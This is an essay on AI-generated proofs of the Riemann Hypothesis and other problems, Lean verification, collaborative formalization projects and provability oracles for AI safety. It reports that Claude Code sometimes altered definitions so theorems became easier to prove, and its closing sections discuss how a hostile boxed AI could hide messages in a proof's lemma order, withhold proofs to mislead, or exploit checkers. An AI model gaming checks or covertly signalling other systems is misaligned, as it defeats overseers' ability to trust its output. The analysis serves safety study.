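Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, explained that Erdős had discussed the problem in three papers. Two of them omit a hypothesis, and without it the problem follows from Brown's criterion. Experts had overlooked this for years. Bloom called the result impressive but said the AI had solved the easier of two versions, which was about as hard as a competition problem. The easier version appears in Erdős's own papers, so the Lean statement was not a mistranslation. A formal statement can match its source and still differ from the question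 people thought was open.

The Erdős site's contributors have since written guidance on how to increase confidence in AI-generated proofs. Tao recommended it to a wider audience just before the solutions to First Proof, a set of ten challenge problems, came out. He wrote that a Lean formalization can provide extremely high confidence when used correctly. But he warned that one written by an AI without a Lean expert's supervision may be unsatisfactory or even worthless as a certificate, because of added axioms, malicious code or a subtly wrong statement. Comparator and a careful reader can deal with those dangers. But someone still has to search the literature and decide which version of the problem was the interesting one.

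### Thurston's standard

William Thurston, another Fields medallist, argued in his 1994 essay "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" that mathematicians advance human understanding, and that proving theorems is only one part of this. He judged their work by whether it helps people think more clearly. Mathematicians are "not trying to meet some abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs", he wrote in a passage quoted in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*.

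Thurston recalled that as a young man he proved theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, so fast that other people left the field. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into teaching others his way of thinking, and that field grew. He also pointed out that mathematicians think of a derivative in many ways, for example as a slope, a rate of change or the best straight-line approximation to a curve. Definitions based on these ideas may be logically equivalent, but a person who knows several can do more than someone who knows only one.

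Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is a severe test of this standard. According to Mint, he wrote that he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he added in a footnote that his summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense". Almost everyone already believed the hypothesis, so mathematicians most wanted an explanation. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said, "We really wanted to know why it was true."

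An author who understands a proof can also answer questions about it. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes an exchange on the Erdős site in which a mathematician posted a partial solution he had found without AI. Tao replied that he saw a flaw. After a rapid exchange of comments, Tao accepted that the argument was correct and wrote that he now saw how it worked. A kernel could have settled whether the argument was valid, but its verdict would not have taught Tao how it worked.

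Alpöge's four-page note does contain some explanation, which thezvi quotes. The proof descends from one by Sergei Stepanov for function fields, where polynomials play the part of whole numbers and the corresponding hypothesis has long been a theorem. Stepanov's method uses repeated zeros. The polynomial (x − 1)²(x − 2)², for example, has degree 4 and two zeros that each count twice. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats. If someone can construct one that has a zero of multiplicity m at each of N points, then

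```
m × N ≤ D,   so   N ≤ D / m
```

This limits how many points there can be. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to repeated zeros, and Alpöge says that finding one is something like differentiating whole numbers. His proof gets a similar effect from a long chain of "theta lifts", which are transformations of highly symmetric functions. Claude suggested a chain of length √X for studying the primes up to X. A specialist can learn something from this outline, but it falls far short of explaining the proof.

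The New Indian Express quotes Tao as saying, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did." He compared the approach to strip-mining, which takes everything of value and leaves the land barren. This seems about right for the first few days, but it may not stay true.

### Explaining the Riemann proof

Much of the original code was unnecessary. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce two shorter versions on 25 November 2026, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). One was written for readability and has about 300,000 lines. The other has about 76,000, less than half a per cent of the original 17.4 million. Both prove the same theorems, including the version for Dirichlet L-functions. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, finished checking the compact version the next day.

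The checker helps people simplify a proof. They can delete a lemma, merge two cases or replace a long calculation, then run the checker to see whether the proof still works. In a prose proof, every simplification risks introducing an error. The checker doesn't measure clarity, though, and the shortest version of a proof may be harder to follow than a longer one.

Rubinstein is also writing a human-readable account of the argument, with help from Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Gemini. The version of 22 November runs to 265 pages but is incomplete because several intermediate results still lack a readable proof. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London expects that mathematicians working together could get a readable version to under 10,000 pages, and perhaps under 1,000, according to HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*. Alpöge was joking when he gave a figure of more than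 250,000 pages, which several news outlets repeated.

Earlier AI results give some grounds for optimism. OpenAI's October release included a 49-page proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann Hypothesis. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University says he has reduced the argument to half a page. In August, after Claude had failed to prove the Riemann Hypothesis but made progress on a related problem, Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine confirmed that progress by a more intuitive route and then went further. In Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis*, he compares Claude to machines that dig up a treasure and himself to archaeologists who want to know how it got there.

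In both cases, the AI's result helped people see what to investigate. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, took a similar view of Alpöge's proof: "Now the work on RH can begin." Incomplete understanding is also normal. Kevin Buzzard remarks in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that some papers have 20 authors who each understand their own part, and nobody who understands the whole. The Riemann proof is different because nobody understood some of its parts at first.

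### The use of truth alone

Many published theorems begin with the words "if the Riemann Hypothesis is true". Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says that a proof would put all of these results on solid ground. In 1976, for instance, Lowell Schoenfeld proved that if the hypothesis is true, then for every x from 2,657 upwards

```
| (number of primes up to x) − li(x) |  <  √x × ln(x) / (8π)
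```

Here li(x) is a standard estimate that anyone can calculate. For x = 10¹⁰⁰, the estimate has 98 digits and the error has at most 51, so nearly the first half of its digits are right. Until November, this error bound depended on an unproved assumption.

Nobody has to understand Alpöge's proof to apply a conditional theorem to it. Once someone has formalized the theorem in Lean, applying it takes one line. Volunteers obtained Robin's inequality in essentially this way.

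If a conditional theorem's own proof exists only on paper, that proof may still contain a mistake. Theorems that assume the Extended Riemann Hypothesis remain conditional, because Alpöge hasn't proved that hypothesis. Mathematicians were already confident that the one Alpöge did prove was true, so its proof mainly changes what they can claim as proven.

Outside pure mathematics, people often need to know only that a claim is true. A company that uses a compression library needs to know that no input makes it lose data, and an elegant reason adds little. e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal* reports that investors see pairing AI with Lean as a way to guarantee that chips, aircraft software and cloud services meet their specifications. Thurston's objection has less force there, because the purpose is a reliable product.

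### Importance and credit

A proof checker also doesn't help us decide which theorems matter or who deserves credit for them. The releases of autumn 2026 made both questions urgent.

Some mathematicians felt OpenAI's October release as a personal loss. According to e15, the French Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin cried so hard when he opened the papers that he woke his daughter, because the AI had resolved 16 problems he had worked on for years. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release a demonstration of power and urged mathematicians to stop cooperating with OpenAI.

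Alpöge's release divided people differently. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" to publish a proof that the author didn't fully understand. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal thought Alpöge should have written an intelligible account first. Calegari defended Alpöge using the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book. Calegari thought Alpöge had found the book containing the proof and had never pretended to have written it in the ordinary way.

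Conrad and Granville have a point about the burden on readers, since a few more weeks of tidying might have removed most of the 17 million lines. But the early release let Sernau, Rubinstein and others start tidying the proof within days. The case for waiting would be much stronger if the proof had come without Lean code, because experts would have had to read it just to learn whether it was correct.

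Eugenia Cheng, a mathematician, denies that such a proof is mathematics. In The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, she compares it to reaching the top of Everest by helicopter, which is an achievement in engineering and has nothing to do with mountaineering. The comparison suits people who value the work of finding a proof, but it suits people who need the result less well, such as anyone with a theorem that assumed the Riemann hypothesis.

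The formal proof doesn't record where its ideas came from. Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps, but we know this only from Alpöge's account. His earlier work with Tristan Buckmaster on fluid equations took its main ideas from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which a list of axioms and lemmas would not show. Fear of losing credit can also discourage people from using AI. Alessandro Masullo, who released his own unfinished proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on the same day as Alpöge, avoided AI partly because a model might use his ideas without crediting him, according to a news report reprinted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*.

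The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each Millennium problem, has to answer these questions officially. Under its rules, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians worldwide must generally accept it. So a paper published in January 2027 could not be considered before January 2029. The institute's website still listed the Riemann Hypothesis as "Unsolved" on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). By the next day it was listed as "Active", according to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*.

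The institute's president, Martin Bridson, called Alpöge's announcement one "of historic significance" but has not said whether Alpöge will get the money. "The rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era," he told the BBC, as International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018) gives the institute sole authority to change or interpret the prize rules.

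The Navier–Stokes problem could be harder to settle. In September, following OpenAI's announcement, the institute described it as "apparently" settled, but it also lists the problem as "Active". In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed the stronger result that a fluid can break down with no external force. Their proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not released at the time. If both results are correct, OpenAI satisfied the official wording first, and Alpöge and Buckmaster answered the question most people cared about.

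### What a proof shows about its author

A hard theorem with a valid proof is good evidence that somebody involved is capable. It is much weaker evidence about what they want. By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence changes the odds that an author is honest as follows:

```
new odds = old odds × P(evidence | honest) / P(evidence | deceptive)
```

Suppose the odds are 4 to 1 that an AI is honest, and a strict checker accepts its proof. A deceptive AI that wanted people to rely on it would be about as likely as an honest one to submit a valid proof, so the odds stay at about 4 to 1. Because the checker accepts only valid proofs, people can safely accept the proof, but they can't use it to tell whether the AI is honest.

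Failed attempts to exploit the checker can give more evidence about the AI. If a deceptive AI tried to exploit the checker in 1 per cent of its submissions, and people caught every attempt, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of a clean record after 300 submissions, so a clean record would count in an AI's favour. But it would not help rule out an AI that behaved well until it found an exploit that was certain to work, or one whose deception had nothing to do with proofs.

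Success in Lean also doesn't carry over to what a model writes in ordinary language. Around the time of Alpöge's announcement, someone asked Claude how likely such an effort was to prove the Riemann Hypothesis in a 40-day window. As thezvi recounts, Claude answered 0.05 per cent and called anything above 0.5 per cent "badly miscalibrated". It later acknowledged that it should have taken the question as a hint that the proof might already exist. The checked proof gave no protection against this bad forecast, though one example doesn't show that Claude's forecasts are generally poor.

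The kernel also doesn't check a model's summary of its own proof. The summary may describe a simpler argument than the one in the code, exaggerate the importance of one idea, or omit an important step. OpenAI's paper on Navier–Stokes apparently presents a different proof from the one in its Lean code, and the kernel could not have detected the difference. The quality of the writing is no longer much of a guide to the quality of the mathematics. Tao told Live Science that a terrible mathematician used to be a terrible writer too, but that "AI has broken that signal".

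Records of how a model worked also have gaps. Anthropic published an annotated export of one of Claude's mathematical research sessions, but it omits the model's private reasoning and shows only how long each silent interval lasted. Claude had no search tool, so it cited the literature from memory, and it wrote the annotations itself afterwards. Readers can check many of the annotations' claims against the messages they cite, which makes them better than an unsupported summary, but readers can't check the missing reasoning.

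A proof assistant can test some statements about a proof. For example, anyone can check a summary's claim that the argument relies on a certain lemma by inspecting the theorem's dependencies, or by removing the lemma and seeing whether the proof still compiles. There is no such test for claims about which idea was decisive, which steps were routine or how the author found them, and only someone who understands the argument is well placed to judge those claims.

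## How do shared projects accept proofs from strangers and machines?

In most large formalization projects, a few experts divide the theorem into lemmas and fix the definitions and statements, and then anyone may prove any lemma. A program builds the project with the new proof and accepts or rejects it. The organisers don't need to know the contributor, who may be a student, a retired engineer or an AI system. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Leonardo de Moura compares the mathematician in charge to a program manager who designs the project and lets people around the world "fill the holes".

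Earlier experiments in open collaboration had no such filter. In the Polymath Project, which Timothy Gowers started in 2009, anyone could work on a research problem online, but human moderators had to check and combine the contributions. Asterisk points out that this limited what the project could do.

### Plans with holes in them

Projects usually plan the work in a document called a blueprint, which gives every definition and lemma in ordinary mathematical language, with a sketch of each proof. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes software by Patrick Massot and others that links each item to its Lean code and draws a graph of which results depend on which, with colours to show progress. An expert writes a lemma's statement in Lean with `sorry` in place of the proof. One person can then prove the lemma while another uses it to prove something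 else.

A shared project has to check that whoever submits a proof hasn't changed the statements or the definitions they rely on, as well as check the proof itself. In Manifund's *formalizing mathematical ai safety research in lean*, a researcher seeking funding reports that Claude Code occasionally changed definitions to make a theorem easier to prove. The altered file can still build without errors.

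This method had its first famous test in December 2020, when Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist at Bonn, asked the Lean community to check a proof of his about "liquid vector spaces", part of a new way to combine algebra with analysis. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* explains that nobody else knew the area well enough to confirm the argument, and that the answer came after half a year. By then the community had checked only the technical theorem at the heart of the proof. Johan Commelin and a dozen or more others finished the rest in July 2022. The project, called the Liquid Tensor Experiment, came to tens of thousands of lines of Lean. Strogatz (2022), in *Can Computers Be Mathematicians?*, called Lean's part in it a big public relations win for the software.

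A second project was much faster. In November 2023, Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao posted a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. The version they proved concerns strings of n bits, which one adds position by position with 1 + 1 = 0. If A is a set of such strings, A + A is the set of all sums of two members of A. The theorem is:

```
If |A + A| ≤ K × |A|, then at most 2K¹² shifted copies
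of some subgroup H cover A, where |H| ≤ |A|.
```

A subgroup here is a nonempty set that contains the sum of any two of its members. If A is a subgroup, then A + A equals A, so K can be 1. More generally, the theorem shows that if A + A contains only a few times as many strings as A, then a limited number of copies of one subgroup cover A.

Tao organised the formalization, and about two dozen people finished it in around three weeks. They spent the first few days deciding how to handle Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty used in the proof, because every later lemma would depend on that choice. Tao then posted lists of open tasks in the Lean community's chat and recorded by hand who had claimed each one. Anyone could take a task or give it back.

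Both projects took a lot of skilled labour. Floris van Doorn told Spektrum that a one-page textbook proof can take days or weeks to formalize by hand, even when the library already has all the concepts. Slides from the Topos Institute (2026) call the Freiman–Ruzsa effort an amazing advance in collaboration, but one that would be prohibitive to repeat across the mathematical literature.

### One lemma from posting to merging

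The Equational Theories Project, which began in September 2024, automated most of the bookkeeping that Tao had done by hand. It set out to determine which laws of magmas imply which others. A magma is a set with an operation, written ◇, that combines any two members into a member of the set and need not obey any other rule. A law is an equation that holds for all members, such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x.

Suppose the organisers want a proof that law 41, x ◇ x = y ◇ z, implies law 46, x ◇ y = z ◇ w. With `op x y` for x ◇ y, a self-contained Lean version is:

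```
theorem law41_implies_law46 (M : Type) (op : M → M → M)
    (h : ∀ x y z, op x x = op y z) :
    ∀ x y z w, op x y = op z w :=
  fun x y z w => (h x x y).symm.trans (h x z w)
```

In the project, such a theorem would go through these steps:

1. An organiser posts the task on GitHub, a site where people share and edit code, often after a discussion in the Lean chat.
2. A volunteer claims the task by commenting on it. A script ensures that only one person holds it at a time.
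3. The volunteer looks for a proof. Law 41 makes x ◇ y and z ◇ w both equal to x ◇ x, so they are equal to each other. The last line of the code turns the first of these equations round and joins it to the second.
4. The volunteer submits the proof as a pull request, which is a proposed change to the project's files. A server builds the project with the change, replays it through Lean's kernel and runs the checker lean4lean. Reviewers also read it.
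5. If the checks and reviews are favourable, the proof joins the main files and a script marks the task as complete.

According to Bolan and colleagues, other large projects have adopted this system, including Kevin Buzzard's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. A project called unsorry goes further by having AI agents choose an open statement, prove it and submit the result. An automatic check then reruns the proof and merges it, with no person judging whether it is correct.

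### Twenty-two million implications

The Equational Theories Project covered the 4,694 laws that use a binary operation at most four times. Each law might imply any other, which makes 22,028,942 possible implications. More than fifty people with varied backgrounds contributed, and they settled the last implication on 14 April 2025, about seven months after the project began.

About 63 per cent of the implications are false, and a single small magma can refute many of them. For example, suppose that on the set containing 0 and 1, x ◇ y is 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. The order of the inputs doesn't matter, so the operation is commutative. But it isn't associative, because (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 1 = 0 while 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 1) = 1, so the commutative law does not imply the associative one. A computer can try all of the about 4.3 billion operations on sets of up to four members. In 165 hours of processor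 time, this search refuted about 13.6 million of the 13.9 million false implications, using only 524 magmas.

For the true implications, contributors relied mainly on automated theorem provers, which search for proofs by applying logical rules systematically and are much older than language models. Other programs translated the provers' output into Lean. Perhaps two dozen false implications remained, and these needed delicate constructions by people. The hardest took several contributors several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean.

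Language models played only a small part. They helped write the software that displayed the results, completed some lines of code, and in one case guessed a set of rewriting rules that settled every implication from one law. On most of the difficult cases, they suggested nothing useful that the contributors hadn't already thought of. The contributors used public models from 2024 and early 2025, before AI systems could formalize whole research papers, so the result is little guide to what today's models would contribute.

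Bolan and colleagues report that many of the informal proofs contained non-trivial errors, which Lean's checks kept out of the final result. A reliable check adds a lot at this scale. In a side experiment, a small neural network learned to predict which implications were true and was right 99.7 per cent of the time, which still left about 66,000 wrong answers. The organisers also replayed the proofs to guard against exploits from AI tools, and barred tactics that rely on compiled code.

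Lean checked 10,657 implications and 586,925 refutations, and programs outside Lean deduced the rest of the 22 million answers. For instance, if law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. If A implies B but not C, then B can't imply C. This reasoning is simple, but anyone who relies on the complete table has to trust the programs that carried it out. The scripts that ran the checks were not formally verified either. A faulty script could have led volunteers to try to prove thousands of false conjectures, and Lean could not have prevented that.

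The project also had too few maintainers at the start. Contributors developed a theory of free magmas before anyone noticed that Mathlib already had one, and by then the maintainers thought it was too late to switch. A proof checker would not have rejected the duplicate, because it was correct.

### Why people still review Mathlib

Mathlib's human reviewers approve every contribution, although Lean has already checked the proofs. They are looking for problems that the kernel cannot detect.

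Definitions matter most because so many other definitions and proofs depend on them. In 2019, Buzzard, Commelin and Massot defined Scholze's perfectoid spaces in Lean. Hartnett reports in *The Effort to Build the Mathematical Library of the Future* that they had to combine more than 3,000 definitions of other objects and 30,000 connections between them. An awkward early definition makes everything built on it harder to use, and correcting it later can break proofs throughout the library.

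*Generality* determines how often people can reuse a theorem. Someone might prove for real numbers that if a ≤ b then a + c ≤ b + c. The same fact holds for whole numbers, fractions and many other systems, so a reviewer would ask for one theorem that covers them all. Otherwise the library would fill with near-copies.

*Maintainability* is about whether a proof keeps working when other parts of the library change. Lean's `simp` tactic simplifies expressions using a long list of known equations. If a proof calls `simp` halfway through, a new equation on the list can change the intermediate result and break the next step. Bolan and colleagues advise maintainers to replace such calls with a version that names the equations it uses.

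*Build time* matters because a slow proof delays every contributor whenever the library is rebuilt from source. A single bad instruction can do more damage by making a tactic run forever. The equation n × 1 = n lets `simp` replace n × 1 with n, but a tactic that applied it from right to left would turn n into n × 1, then n × 1 × 1, and so on. Asher (2026) recounts in *Formalize everything, now!* that Buzzard found Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as all of Mathlib, though its text is only five or six times as long.

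This sort of care takes time. Asher puts Mathlib at about 2.5 million lines after seven years of work by hundreds of mathematicians, an average of roughly 360,000 lines a year. At that rate, the 13 million lines Claude wrote in 11 days would take about 36 years to go through Mathlib's process. The library has probably grown faster than this average in recent years, but no plausible increase would let people review everything AI can now write.

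To avoid adding to the work of Mathlib's reviewers, the organisers of Tau Ceti, the AI-written library that contains Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups, have promised not to push any of its material into Mathlib. Mathlib's contributors may adapt that material for their own submissions, so AI-written mathematics can still enter Mathlib if a person reworks it and takes it through review.

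### The dispute over AI-written libraries

On 28 September 2026, Asher called for a formal library of all known mathematics, to be built as soon as possible. He argues mainly that new AI results often rest on older mathematics that nobody has formalized. When OpenAI's AI disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, the new argument was short but used class field theory, an advanced part of number theory. A formalization that assumed two results from that theory took about 33,000 lines. The complete version took 1.2 million lines, about 36 times as many. Each group now builds such foundations for itself, in incompatible forms. Asher wants them built once, in a single public library.

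He supports a proposal by the mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman for a Mathematics Autoformalization Project, modelled on the Human Genome Project. Lichtman's rough estimate is that all known mathematics would take about 10 billion lines of Lean, which would take humans 28,000 years to review at Mathlib's average rate. Axiom makes a similar case for its formalization of the Stacks Project. One of its staff told Mehta that algebraic geometry had been a "huge black hole" in formalized mathematics, and the company wants AI agents to have a verified foundation for their work.

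Less than three weeks later, seven prominent Lean users published a warning, *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026). They also want nearly all of mathematics formalized, with plenty of help from AI, but they are deeply concerned by calls to do it as quickly as possible. In their view, a formal proof of a theorem that nobody doubted is valuable only if people use it to do more mathematics. "A lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all," they write, because it could waste millions of dollars, discourage people from doing the job properly and disrupt the habits that research depends on.

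Avigad and colleagues' main example is sphere packing, where they accuse the company Math Inc. of trying to "hijack" the mathematicians' project. The original team found that cleaning up the company's AI-generated code was more trouble than it was worth, so they discarded it and continued with their own version, still using AI. Avigad and colleagues also expect Anthropic's code for Fermat's Last Theorem to have little lasting value.

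Tau Ceti is an attempt to formalize mathematics quickly while keeping the results reusable. People write roadmaps of what to formalize and rubrics for judging code. AIs write the code and review it. The rubrics include checks for mistranslated statements, vacuously true theorems, and proofs that merely move the difficulty somewhere else. The organisers aim for mathematics that is correct, formal and reusable, and leave elegance and explanation to libraries such as Mathlib. They argue that an early, basic version gives researchers something to build on and doesn't prevent anyone from writing a better one.

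They also admit that definitions written by AI are "a priori, untrustworthy". They respond by building a great deal on top of each definition, since a wrong one should eventually cause trouble. This is reasonable for definitions that many theorems use in different ways, but it protects less against errors in specialised ones, especially if the AI reviewers have the same blind spots as the AI authors.

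The positions are closer than the two titles suggest. Asher agrees that the Fermat code would be hard to build on and wants each concept defined only once. The seven-author warning, *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* (Alonso, 2026), says most of mathematics could be formalized within three years and calls for resources for Tau Ceti. The two sides disagree mainly about how much harm a rough first version does.

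Accepting bad code would do little harm if AI could easily fix it later. Avigad and colleagues think this approach is counterproductive, and the sphere-packing team's experience supports them, but that team's code dates from February 2026. Taylor, a mathematician who formalizes his own papers with AI, says that the code he got in February was extremely poor and that quality has improved dramatically since. Buzzard said in September, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*, that AI formalizations were "now robust enough to be built upon". The Fermat proof shows that AI can build on its own lemmas through many layers. It is weaker evidence that other projects can use those lemmas, because many cover only the special cases that this proof needed.

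A rough version might also discourage people from writing a good one. So far it hasn't stopped Buzzard or the sphere-packing team, but both had started before the AI versions appeared. A student may find it harder to justify a thesis on formalizing a theorem that an AI has already formalized. Tau Ceti's organisers have offered to delete material that gets in the way of a student's project, but they won't hold back whole subjects such as differential geometry.

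The two approaches can be combined. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* describes Tao's suggestion of automatically generating libraries of rough proofs for people to refine. Taylor describes a smaller example in Banach lattice theory, a branch of analysis. His colleague David Muñoz-Lahoz used AI to put the core of the subject into a reusable library within two months and now teaches others to contribute. A specialist who knows which definitions a field needs may be able to keep up with AI in that field, even if nobody can across all of mathematics.

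### Which jobs can be open to anyone?

Proving a fixed statement is the easiest job to open to strangers. A server can run each submission through Comparator, with the project's own statement as the challenge. The same procedure works for counterexamples and for shorter or faster versions of old proofs. Contributors don't need a reputation, and in the Equational Theories Project even Tao's proofs had to pass Lean's checks.

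Anyone can also propose a definition or a new statement, but someone who knows the subject has to read it before others build on it. That person should be known to the project, so that others can judge their competence and later ask them to explain or repair their choices.

The checking system needs the tightest control, because a contributor who could edit the build script could make the system accept anything. Even in Tau Ceti, a human administrator has to approve changes to the infrastructure. The project also warns people who depend on the library to use only marked versions, because the others have not had a security audit.

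Known people also have to decide what the project is for, since no automatic check can determine which theorems deserve the effort, and to limit how much arrives at once. Tau Ceti normally allows at most 3,000 added lines in a pull request. This is sensible even when every line is correct, because a reviewer who receives a million lines is unlikely to notice the one definition that matters.

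## What could a machine that outputs only checked proofs do for AI safety?

A formalization project can accept a proof from anyone once a trusted person has written the statement. People who worry about advanced AI have asked whether this arrangement could extend to an AI that is far more intelligent than any person and may want to do harm. The AI would be able to affect the world only by submitting proofs, and a checker would discard every proof that fails. Would this machine be safe, and could it help make other AI systems safe?

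### The provability oracle

The best-known version of the thought experiment is Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an unfinished dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on the theory of safe AI. In the dialogue, Alice proposes an oracle, meaning an AI that only answers questions. Bob keeps finding ways it could still do harm, and Alice responds with restrictions. Each one removes a danger and costs something:

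| Restriction | Danger it addresses | What people give up |
|---|---|---|
| The AI only answers questions | It acts directly on the world | An AI that can build things itself |
| It runs in a sealed chamber on the Moon, inside several layers of simulation | It uses robots, or sends signals through its own hardware | Tools and live information |
| Its answers are a few bits long and come at a fixed time | It manipulates its readers, or hides messages in its timing | Designs, plans and explanations |
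| It proves only theorems chosen in advance, and only the checker's verdict comes out | It picks answers that lead to a future it prefers | Every question that isn't a theorem |

Before the last restriction, Alice suggests asking which of two policies would do more to protect the world from dangerous AI. Even though the answer is a single bit, it isn't safe, because nobody can check it and a hostile AI could name the policy that makes it easier for another hostile AI to take over later.

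In Alice's final design, the AI sends a verifier its proofs of theorems in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory without the axiom of choice. The verifier outputs 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys it. Bob agrees that this might work, "but unfortunately it's now useless". He had warned earlier that safety has to justify what is given up for it. He would not give up a more useful AI that acts freely for an oracle that is only 0.01 per cent safer.

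### Releasing only the verdict

Even a proof that a checker has accepted may be worth hiding, because it can carry a message. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2010) points out in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* that a valid proof of the Riemann Hypothesis could also contain an encoded threat that tricks people into giving the AI more influence. The same proof can be written in many valid ways. If it has 100 lemmas that can go in any order, there are about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders, enough to encode a message of about 65 characters. The message could be for other AI systems, since people seldom read millions of lines of Lean but AI systems do, for example when someone asks them to shorten a proof.

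Christiano's filter reports only whether the AI found a proof, and always after exactly ten minutes. If it reports success, the theorem is true, provided that the checker is sound and the statement faithful. A failure is much harder to interpret, because the theorem may be false or too difficult, or the AI may have withheld a proof. An AI that can prove all ten theorems on a list can produce any of 1,024 patterns of verdicts by choosing which proofs to withhold. It might prove every theorem that favours one design for a new AI and none that favours a safer design, which would give a misleading overall picture even though every reported success was correct.

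If the proof is destroyed, the reader also loses the argument, including its lemmas and techniques, and the chance to check it again. When Lean's developers fixed the kernel bug behind the false Collatz disproof, anyone who had kept an old proof could run it through the corrected kernel. A destroyed proof can't be rechecked, so the checkers have to be right the first time.

Christiano points out that yes-or-no answers can be enough to reconstruct a proof. The user asks whether there is a proof of length 1, then of length 2, and so on until the answer is yes. The user then asks whether a proof of that length begins with 0, then whether one begins with 00 or 01, and so on. This takes about two questions per bit, so a file the size of the 61.6-gigabyte export of the Riemann proof would take about a trillion questions. Christiano mentions a cleverer method that needs only about 80 questions for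 a proof a trillion bits long. If all the answers are honest, the result is the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs the AI could find, so the AI can't choose what it contains.

The weak point is the "no" answers, which the checker can't verify. Christiano planned to use a fresh AI for each question, releasing it if it found a proof and destroying it if it didn't. Commenters objected that the AIs might predict one another's choices and all withhold the shorter proofs, even to their own detriment, so that the user reconstructs a proof the AIs prefer. Christiano first conceded that he couldn't prove how a rational AI would behave, and later added that the scheme "doesn't work at all". The user can still trust a single verified success, but not a long series of answers whose meaning depends on the failures.

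### The missing theorem

Bob's main objection is about how useful the machine would be, not about the box. When Alice proposes asking it whether the Riemann Hypothesis is provable, he asks how that would save the world. She replies that the machine could take mathematics further than people would in two hundred years. Bob accepts that some fields would be decades ahead, but thinks MIRI's would have gained only a week or a month, because its researchers almost never knew exactly which theorem they wanted. Most of their work was "in thinking up the theorems, not proving them". Alice's example has since come true, but the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has no obvious bearing on whether AI systems are safe.

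Bob's estimate follows from simple arithmetic. If proving theorems takes up a fraction s of a field's working time, and a machine makes it instantaneous, the field speeds up by this factor:

```
speed-up = 1 / (1 − s)
```

The field moves ten times as fast if s is 90 per cent, but only 11 per cent faster if s is 10 per cent. Saving a month in ten years corresponds to an s of less than 1 per cent.

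*Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a plan that could save the world by proving theorems, without anyone having to explain the proofs to people, "would immediately trump everything else". He imagines aliens who promise a safe superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. People would then have a plausible way to reach safety, because a machine that only proves theorems might be much easier to build safely than one that acts in the world. As far as anyone knows, no theorem plays this role in reality.

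A theorem that an advanced AI is safe is hard to state because it would have to include a mathematical description of the AI, the world it acts in and what counts as a good outcome. Without these, a proof can easily be useless. For example, it is easy to prove that some procedure always picks the best of finitely many actions, because it can score them all and take the highest. This theorem is trivial because it assumes that someone can already score every action correctly. Anyone who could write down those scores would have done most of the work of making AI safe before the prover started.

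Even a supporter of the mathematical approach accepts much of this. *Why theorems?*, a short defence of theorems in safety research, concedes that formulating the right theorem is probably harder than proving it. Its author would also be comfortable switching on an AI that was safe if and only if the Goldbach conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is true, because mathematicians are already confident enough of the conjecture without a proof. In that case the hard part would be connecting the AI's safety to the conjecture, and an oracle that proved the conjecture would add little.

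### Using proofs to speed up theory

Bob probably underestimates how much fast proofs would change research. If it takes a month to find out whether a conjecture is true, a researcher can test only twelve a year and has to choose them cautiously. If it takes an hour, they could test thousands, including wild guesses, and learn from the disproofs which definitions to abandon. That would help them think up theorems faster too. Bob's figure is probably too low because it describes how MIRI worked without the machine, though he may still be right that ideas would remain the bottleneck.

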